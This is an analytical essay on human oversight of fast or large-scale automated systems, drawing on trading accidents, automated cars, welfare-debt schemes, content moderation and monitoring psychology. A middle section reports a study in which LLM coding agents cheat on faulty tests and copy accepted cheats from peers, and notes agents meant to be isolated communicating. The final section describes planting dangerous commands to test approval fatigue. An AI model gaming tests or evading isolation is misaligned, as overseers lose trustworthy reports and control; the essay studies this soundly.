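Some drivers need far longer than others to take over from an automated car, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning the car should give. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, therefore propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. From the warning times that earlier studies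 recommended, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, or 8.65 seconds in total. Researchers have often tested a shorter warning of seven seconds, and in one such study drivers had a poor grasp of the situation around them. However, drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them.

The buffer is needed because these studies measure takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, when the car may still be heading for the obstacle. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, since a hazard that appears late could lead to both a hurried takeover and a crash. But the finding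 fits the idea that hurried drivers spend less time understanding the situation before they act.

In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver relying on that request would have had to react five or six times faster than the average driver. A driver watching the road might have seen the problem earlier, so the time available to intervene also depends on where the supervisor is looking.

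### Automatic responses to fast failures

Machines were acting faster than their supervisors could long before AI. A fuse cuts off a short circuit before anyone could reach the switch, and nobody regards this as a loss of human control. Bainbridge explained in 1983 how an operator's role depends on the time available. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. With less time, operators may still cope by using responses they have practised on a simulator until they no longer need to think about them. If the response takes more steps than a person can complete in time, the machine must do some of them.

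Bainbridge wanted automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds, "whatever the investment needed". She argued that if engineers can't make such a response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Her example was the pressurised water reactor. Sensors measure things such as temperature, pressure and the flow of neutrons. If a reading passes its limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a reactor trip. No operator has to approve the trip, because people made that decision years earlier, when they chose what to measure and where to set the limits.

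This works because the danger shows up in physical quantities, and because dropping the rods is nearly always safe, although the core still needs cooling afterwards. Not every machine has such a safe state. Bainbridge pointed out that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised and can't just be shut down.

Automation can also hide a problem until the time to intervene has run out. Suppose a tank starts to leak and a controller keeps its level constant by opening the inlet valve further. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movements in what they control. Here, an alarm on the valve's position would reveal the leak much sooner than one on the level.

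### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets also have automatic protection, based on prices and positions instead of temperatures. On 6 May 2010 it stopped a crash that people could see but couldn't explain. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives the findings of the CFTC and the SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and securities. At 2.32 p.m. a fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

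Between 2.41 and 2.45 the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent. Traders watching their screens couldn't tell whether they were looking at faulty data, someone's mistake or a disaster they hadn't heard about. At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic rule at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. According to CME Group (2010), the pause gave traders the chance to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. CME was praising its own mechanism, but the timing of the recovery supports its claim.

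Five seconds is about enough time for a distracted driver to take hold of the wheel. Nobody understood the crash that quickly, and regulators took almost five months to publish their main findings. The exchange's rule could act in time because it only had to detect that waiting orders were about to push the price too far, which didn't require anyone to understand the crash.

Shares in individual companies fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause after a sharp fall so that staff could assess the situation. These firms were also the usual buyers, so when they paused, some sell orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and a few shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

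A pause that protects one firm can therefore make things worse for everybody else, which is a good reason to stop the whole market at once. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. US share markets had one that day, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones average, and the fall stopped just short of that. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, which normally halts trading for 15 minutes.

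### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million even though its staff had plenty of warning. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders in late July 2012 but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg could no longer count the shares it had traded, so once it started on an order, it would keep trading after the order was filled.

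The first sign came at 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, when one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9.30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An engineer who understood the message could have prevented all of the harm in that hour and a half, working at an ordinary human pace.

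After 9.30 the staff had far less time. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff noticed right away that large positions were building up in one account, but they took much longer to understand what was happening. The account collected trades from several sources, and the staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their risk screen gave no alarms, didn't show the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those as well.

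Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Its staff could have stopped the loss by disconnecting the system before looking for the fault, but Knight had no procedure that told them when to do this. Allowing staff to stop a machine before they diagnose the fault can save more time than giving them a better display.

Knight also lacked adequate pre-trade limits on this system. These are automatic checks that can reject an order before it leaves the firm if the order is too large, seems to duplicate an earlier one, or would take the firm's total exposure above a set amount. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders, and the unwanted positions grew to more than $6 billion. Checking the price of each order would not have been enough, because an order that nobody asked for can still have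 a sensible price. A program that compared incoming orders with outgoing ones would easily have detected the fault.

### Citigroup: warnings and hard blocks

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. At 8.54, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. This created an instruction to sell shares worth $444 billion.

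The trader did check the total, but in a field that calculated it by multiplying the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the right total.

At 8.56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. Some came from *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and these cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The others came from *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, and the trader did so without scrolling down. One soft block should have shown the value of the whole basket of shares, but it showed only that market data was missing. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

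Selling began less than a minute later. Further automatic controls suspended 242 running orders worth $163 billion. At 9.07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting to see that the desk held about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold. Instead the screen showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it held, and the gap was growing fast. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9.10 and 30 seconds. By then an index of European shares had dropped by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

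Detection took about ten of the nearly fourteen minutes, while understanding, deciding and acting together took three and a half. The risk screen revealed the problem when the order screen had not, because its figure didn't come from the faulty field. It served much the same purpose as the directly wired displays in Bainbridge's control room.

The teams monitoring the trading did worse than the trader. One team had handed over its duties that morning because of staff leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on, even though it was calling the bank's trading desks to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

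The trader was in the loop and could have spent an hour reading all forty screenfuls of warnings before any shares were sold, so the machine's speed mattered only in the fourteen minutes after selling began.

Unlike a warning, a hard block doesn't depend on someone reading and understanding it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had none. The same limit there would have cancelled the entire order, even though the limit was almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. A limit can therefore be loose enough to avoid interfering with normal business and still prevent a disaster.

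People also have to keep limits up to date. Another of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5 per cent from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised this limit to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that a 5 per cent limit would have suspended more. Although the accident lasted only fourteen minutes, staff had had 26 months to correct this error, one of the human errors behind it.

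### When no gauge shows the harm

In both the reactor and the market, events move too fast for people to intervene, so people set limits in advance instead. Engineers made this change long before AI.

The trading accidents support the case for limits fairly well. Automatic controls blocked or suspended most of Citigroup's mistaken order, and in 2010 a five-second pause did what no trader could have done in that time. But regulators investigate accidents and look for missing controls, so their reports contain little evidence about how often limits stop good trades, or what that costs. People were also still needed at Citigroup, where the controls let billions of dollars of orders through and a person who noticed a strange number stopped the rest.

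An automatic limit depends on a quantity that shows the harm, such as a price, a position or a temperature. A wrong classification may not show up in any such quantity. The bank's program in the earlier example blocks about 11,000 of every million payments as possible fraud. If a faulty update makes it block 50,000, a limit on the number of blocked payments can halt the program almost at once. But if the update makes it block legitimate payments from, for example, customers who have recently moved house, while the total stays at about 11,000, the limit won't halt it.

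Without a detectable sign, the intervention window never opens. This would be just as true of a program that handled ten payments a day.

The bank can try to measure wrong classifications by counting complaints or investigating a random sample of blocked payments. Either method detects some of the errors, and the count can trigger a limit, but only after a delay. If customers take two days to complain and the program handles a million payments a day, it will have processed two million before the first complaint arrives. A slower program would do less damage in that time, but the larger problem is that nobody yet knows anything is wrong.

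### Required speed and chosen speed

Sometimes the task determines how long people have to intervene. Operators cannot choose how fast a reactor fails once the failure has started, but a car can be slowed down. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver has fourteen seconds over the same distance. Liang and colleagues describe automated cars that slow down while they ask the driver to take over, which gives the driver more time to respond.

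Traders often have even more freedom to choose how fast they trade. The fund that set off the 2010 crash had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price. This time it sold them in about 20 minutes. Citigroup's algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so when the trader cancelled the order, it had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received. Traders use this method to get a price close to the day's average, but here it also gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

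Competition makes the distinction less clear. A firm that offers to buy and sell shares will lose money if it alone slows down, because faster rivals will trade against its old prices. But an exchange can slow all of its members together, as CME did for five seconds, so a speed that each firm has to match may still be a choice for the market as a whole.

Other kinds of work don't need the speed. If a developer doesn't read finished code until Monday, the result is usually just a delay. Military commanders may also have some choice about how long their staff spend on each target. When people say there was no time to check, it is worth asking what would have happened if they had taken the time.

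Under Bainbridge's rule, a plant that can fail too fast for people to intervene must respond automatically or not be built. Where people chose the speed, they can also slow the machine down or pause it. Knight could have disconnected its order system at 9.31 and lost some business that morning. Instead, the firm kept the system running while its technicians looked for the fault, and lost $10 million a minute.

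## Scale: more decisions than people can review, and one error made many times

A pause gives people time to look into a problem, but it is little help if millions of cases are waiting for them. Suppose every decision a system makes could safely wait a week. Somebody would still have to look at each one, and if new cases arrived faster than people could examine them, the backlog would keep growing. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available people can examine properly in a given time. A simple multiplication gives the number of people a system needs:

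reviewers needed at any moment = cases per second × seconds per review

If two cases arrive every second and each takes 30 seconds to check, 60 people must be checking cases at any given time. The same calculation applies to bank payments, social media posts and military targets, though a proper check takes much longer for some than for others.

### Reviewing 245 decisions a second

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons whenever they remove or restrict something a user has posted, and to send those reasons to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 such decisions from the previous 180 days, 43 per cent of them fully automated. That is about 21 million a day, or 245 a second. Checking each one for 30 seconds would require about 7,300 people on duty at all times. With 40-hour weeks,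 that means about 31,000 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays and busy periods.

This is a lot of people, but not an impossible number for 367 platforms, some of which belong to the world's richest companies. At 30 seconds a case, the main obstacle is cost. But 30 seconds is enough only for easy cases, and only if reviewers are as careful on the thousandth check of the day as on the first. If they needed five minutes to watch a video or work out what a joke meant, the platforms would need more than 300,000 reviewers.

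The 43 per cent is less reliable than the total, because platforms report automation differently. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the reports that the eight largest social media platforms published for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, but their reports described extensive automated moderation.

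The total is also incomplete. In its report, YouTube listed about 30 million decisions it had made on users' content on its own initiative, but only 170,000 of these appeared in the database. The eight platforms filed 630 million decisions in that half-year, and more than four fifths came from Facebook, TikTok and Pinterest, so most of the extra reviewers would have to work for a few companies.

The database records only restrictions, so its biggest omission is the content that platforms leave up. As with the bank's fraud alarms, checking every entry would reveal the wrongful removals, which users can also appeal, but not the threats and scams that the system missed. To find them all, reviewers would have to check everything that people post. If platforms restrict one item in a hundred, for example, that would take 730,000 people working at every moment instead of 7,300.

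The platforms publish estimates of what they miss. *Recall* is the share of all rule-breaking content that a system catches. Trujillo and colleagues report that Facebook put its recall at 52 per cent and its overall accuracy at 100 per cent, presumably after rounding. YouTube gave an accuracy of 98.9 per cent for user content and a recall of 0.15 per cent. Taken literally, YouTube's system misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations. Platforms may define these measures differently, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them. But a system can have both high accuracy and low recall when violations are rare, as in the example of the bank.

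### What a sample can find

People don't have to check every decision to learn whether a system makes mistakes. They can draw cases at random and examine those properly. If a fraction p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, this has to fall to 5 per cent, which happens when

n ≈ 3 / p

A reviewer has to check about 300 cases to find an error that affects one decision in 100, and about 30,000 to find one that affects one in 10,000. At 30 seconds each, 30,000 cases take 250 hours, or about six weeks of work for one person.

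This formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, so a sample of 30,000 works as well for a system that makes a billion decisions as for one that makes a million. Larger systems therefore need a smaller share of their decisions reviewed. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can supervise a system at machine scale.

An error that is rare as a percentage can still harm many people. A mistake in one of every 10,000 of the 21 million daily decisions in the EU database would mean about 2,100 wrong decisions a day. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random cases a day would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one that day. Measuring how common the mistake is takes far more work than finding it once. To estimate its frequency to within about 10 per cent of the true rate, reviewers would need to find nearly 400 examples, which means checking almost four million cases.

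The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need to review twice as many cases. If they have no independent way to find the right answer, as with many risk scores, a larger sample doesn't help.

Random samples are especially bad at finding errors that mainly affect small groups. Suppose posts in one small language account for one in 1,000 of a platform's decisions, and the system gets 10 per cent of them wrong. These errors affect only one in 10,000 decisions across the whole platform, so a random sample needs 30,000 cases to have a good chance of including one. If reviewers sample only posts in that language, they need just 30 cases for about the same chance.

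That requires records of which language each post is in. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms don't have to state a post's language when they file a decision in the EU database. The platforms' own reports should fill part of this gap, because the Commission asks for accuracy figures in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

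Even with good records, reviewers can only sample the groups they think of. A platform could divide its decisions by 24 languages, ten kinds of rule and four kinds of media, and check 30 cases in each of the 960 combinations. That is about 29,000 checks, which is feasible. But people choose these categories in advance. A bank that divided its payments by country and amount would still miss the fault from the earlier example, where a program blocked customers who had recently moved house. A complaint from one of those customers might reveal more than thousands of random checks.

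### How many machines one person can supervise

Robots that work alone for a while and then need attention pose the same capacity problem. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate at once:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Neglect time is how long the robot then works acceptably by itself. If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for four and a half minutes, one person can operate ten. The developers who run three coding agents at once can spend at most a third of their time on each.

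In practice people reach a limit sooner, because they have to remember what each robot was doing, and this takes more effort as the number of robots grows. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites tests with simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding more levelled off at about eight robots, but also mentions tasks with no such plateau. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing the robots down can also raise fan-out. A slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer, but it gets less done.

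A robot may also be going wrong while it seems to be doing well. Olsen and Goodrich describe one that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. Users often noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything. Someone who attends to a robot only when it asks for help would miss these problems.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If every car were on the road, each could have had an average of 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour. The fleet had grown to 3,500 by June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026).

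Waymo's assistants answer requests that a car sends when its software is uncertain, and the car can reject their advice. They don't continuously monitor any car, so one person isn't overseeing 43 cars. If the software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty, the car doesn't send a request. The assistants can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The senator's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the fan-out or tell whether 70 assistants are too few.

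An average may be misleading anyway. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one operator would be with ten robots that each learn a task and occasionally need rescuing. In the most demanding of four tasks, each robot needs help about 3 per cent of the time, so the operator would be busy about 31 per cent of the time. If the robots needed help independently of one another, two or more would need it at once only about 4 per cent of the time. But as the paper notes, averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. An event that affects all ten robots may make them all need help at once.

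This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

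Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. Something similar happened in Beijing that September, when hail forced cars from another company, Pony.ai, to pull over. According to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, one remote assistant spent several hours checking stopped cars and calling passengers.

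Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It responded to the backlog by giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could decide for themselves more often. This may well be the safer choice, since a car that waits in the road for an answer is a hazard too. But a human check that worked for a small fleet had become a danger in a large one, and the company dealt with this partly by relying on the check less.

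### The same mistake in every case

One fault in a program can produce hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, just as one power cut can trigger requests for help from hundreds of cars. A correlated error is the same mistake made in many cases because one system, or copies of it, decides them all.

If 100 clerks decide 1,000 cases each, and each clerk independently has a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a certain rule, then on average one clerk misunderstands it and makes 1,000 wrong decisions. It is very unlikely that more than three clerks do. If one program with the same 1 per cent chance of containing the mistake decides all the cases instead, the average number of wrong decisions is still 1,000, but usually there are none, and one time in a hundred all 100,000 are wrong.

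The clerks' mistakes are also easier to notice. If two clerks treat similar cases differently, a supervisor or an applicant may ask why. A program treats similar cases alike, so comparing its decisions doesn't reveal its mistakes. Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million moderation decisions and found that platforms applied 99 per cent of them uniformly across the European Economic Area. A mistaken rule applied this way affects users in thirty countries at once.

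When one program repeats a mistake, people can correct it everywhere by changing that program. If the system keeps good records, they can also find everyone the mistake affected, which is much easier than tracking down the scattered errors of 100 clerks.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a simple mistake can affect hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office generally had only their annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year and compared the result with what people had reported.

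Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax records would show A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. If the person couldn't disprove this with old payslips, the government could claim a debt.

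The mistake was to treat an average as proof of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The division was correct, so doing it twice, as Prony's workers did with their calculations, would not have revealed the mistake.

A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 reported that automation had raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

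Michigan made much the same mistake with unemployment benefits. Its system, MiDAS, began issuing fraud findings in October 2013. According to claimants' allegations, which a federal appeals court set out in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter and treated any mismatch with the weekly reports as possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account the claimant no longer used, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

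The state's unemployment agency later reviewed these findings and initially reported that 93 per cent of 22,427 fully automated ones were wrong. By 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 of them and found 85 per cent wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Human involvement was therefore not enough to prevent a high error rate. It may have lowered the rate, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases.

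Both schemes only applied rules and arithmetic to records, so the problem of scale can arise without image recognition or predictions of what people will do. Reviewers could also have found the right answers independently by looking at payslips.

There was also enough capacity to find the mistake. At an error rate of 85 per cent, anyone who properly checked three random MiDAS findings would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of finding a wrong one. In Australia, some officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging would be inconsistent with the law. From March 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also cancelled individual debts because averages didn't prove them. The government accepted those decisions but didn't change the scheme. It stopped relying on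 averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

Clerks trained to apply the same unlawful rule by hand would also have produced correlated errors. But at 20,000 reviews a year, they would have needed two decades to reach as many people as Robodebt did in four years. Manual work was slow, which limited the damage a bad rule could do. Automation removed that limit and made it easy to send a debt notice without first checking whether the debt existed. Recipients then had to do the checking themselves, using payslips that were sometimes years old and that they had to find.

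### When copies influence one another

AI agents can read each other's work, so one agent's mistake may lead others to make it too. This differs from a bank's fraud program, where payments don't influence each other, and from Robodebt, where one wrong debt didn't cause the next. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group of AI agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself.

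*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence of how bad behaviour can spread, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. Agents were told not to write special cases for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

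Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Teams that produced cheats might have differed in other ways, so in later experiments Vaid planted the file and changed one feature at a time. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent in the main model, and from 9 to 86 per cent in an older one, GPT-4.1. The 44 per cent is far above the rate for agents working alone, perhaps because the agents had learned that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid told lone agents this, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing a cheat.

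Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each program and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat and the verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated too. Vaid suggests that the cheats gave agents a method as well as permission, since every correct program failed and the cheats showed how to pass. A reviewer that catches more than 99 per cent of cheats may therefore do limited good if the rejected work stays where other agents can read it.

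Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. The agents worked on a problem over several rounds and could see what six neighbours had written in the previous round, this time without labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, the share of cheats rose to 30 per cent three rounds after the first cheats appeared. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12 per cent. In teams, one warning was much less effective if the check had already accepted the cheat.

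These rates may not be typical of AI agents, because the first 14 experiments, including the networks, all used one OpenAI model. In a later experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The cheating also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Even so, the results undermine the assumption, built into the formula n ≈ 3/p, that p is a property of the system that stays the same while people measure it. Testing thousands of Vaid's agents one at a time would give a precise estimate of 7 per cent, but that figure would be a poor guide to how the same agents behave in a team. A sample from an early round would also underestimate the cheating a few rounds later. The supervisor has to examine the group as it works, including the shared file, as well as its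 individual members.

People influence each other too, and Vaid explains the results partly with research on how people break rules more readily when they see others do so. But copies of a single model tend to respond to the same file in the same way, whereas a human team is more likely to include somebody who objects. There can also be too many agents for people to follow the communication between them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents.

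Vaid controlled every agent in the networks and could read everything they wrote. Companies won't have that access when their agents deal with customers' and suppliers' agents. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can produce failures that fall outside any single organisation's controls. A company could check all of its own agents and still be unable to find or correct the agent that first made the mistake.

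## What monitoring does to attention and skill

Long, uneventful monitoring dulls people's attention, so reviewers are less careful at the end of a shift than at the start. They also find a smaller share of the errors when one case in ten thousand is wrong than when one in ten is. Any estimate of review capacity assumes that neither happens. Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to correct the machine. Psychologists described most of these effects long before current AI systems existed.

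### Long watches and rare signals

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and to report its rare double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

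Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore had to rely on automatic alarms to detect unlikely faults. Managers often tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

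People often miss rare signals, even when they monitor for only a short time. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This is probably because people give up on an image sooner when they haven't found anything for a long time.

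This is one reason a more reliable machine's remaining errors are harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of a machine's decisions and misses errors at the rates Wolfe found. If 10 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the reviewer misses 16 of the 100 errors. If engineers cut the error rate to 1 per cent, the reviewer misses three of the ten errors that remain.

The better machine is still safer. Even if its reviewer stopped looking, only ten errors would get through, while 16 get through with the worse machine and an attentive reviewer. But the review has lost most of its value, since the same 1,000 checks now remove seven errors instead of 84. An organisation that tested its reviewers on the old machine would expect them to miss one or two of the ten errors, but they would miss three. This matters most where a single error can be disastrous.

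The errors that remain may also be subtle, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. And people relax when a machine does well. Bainbridge warned that operators won't monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Someone who only watches also understands less of what is going on. Psychologists call a person's grasp of the relevant facts and what they mean "situation awareness". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with a computer adviser, which then failed. People who had left more of the decisions to the computer tended to have poorer situation awareness, and those with poorer awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell mainly because people went from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

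Bainbridge had noticed the same thing in control rooms. Operators who ran a process by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have time to do this.

### Approving one command after another

A developer who supervises a coding agent is rarely idle, because the agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Dangerous requests are rare, as faults are in an automated plant, but the developer has to answer every request. This can lead the developer to scrutinize requests less carefully over time, which is called approval fatigue.

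The largest test of this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company's coding agent would no longer ask most users to approve each action. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

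The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change.

Using both checks together would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught about 15 per cent of those it blocked, so they did worse where a second check would have been most useful.

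Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the fresh ones, 83 per cent would still have approved the dangerous command. Many may already have been in the habit of approving commands. Their own files were not at risk, and many may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

That artificial setting is a good reason not to treat 13.6 per cent as the rate for developers at work. It explains the decline from 17 to 5 per cent less well, because the setting was equally artificial throughout, although the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the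 classifier blocked, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

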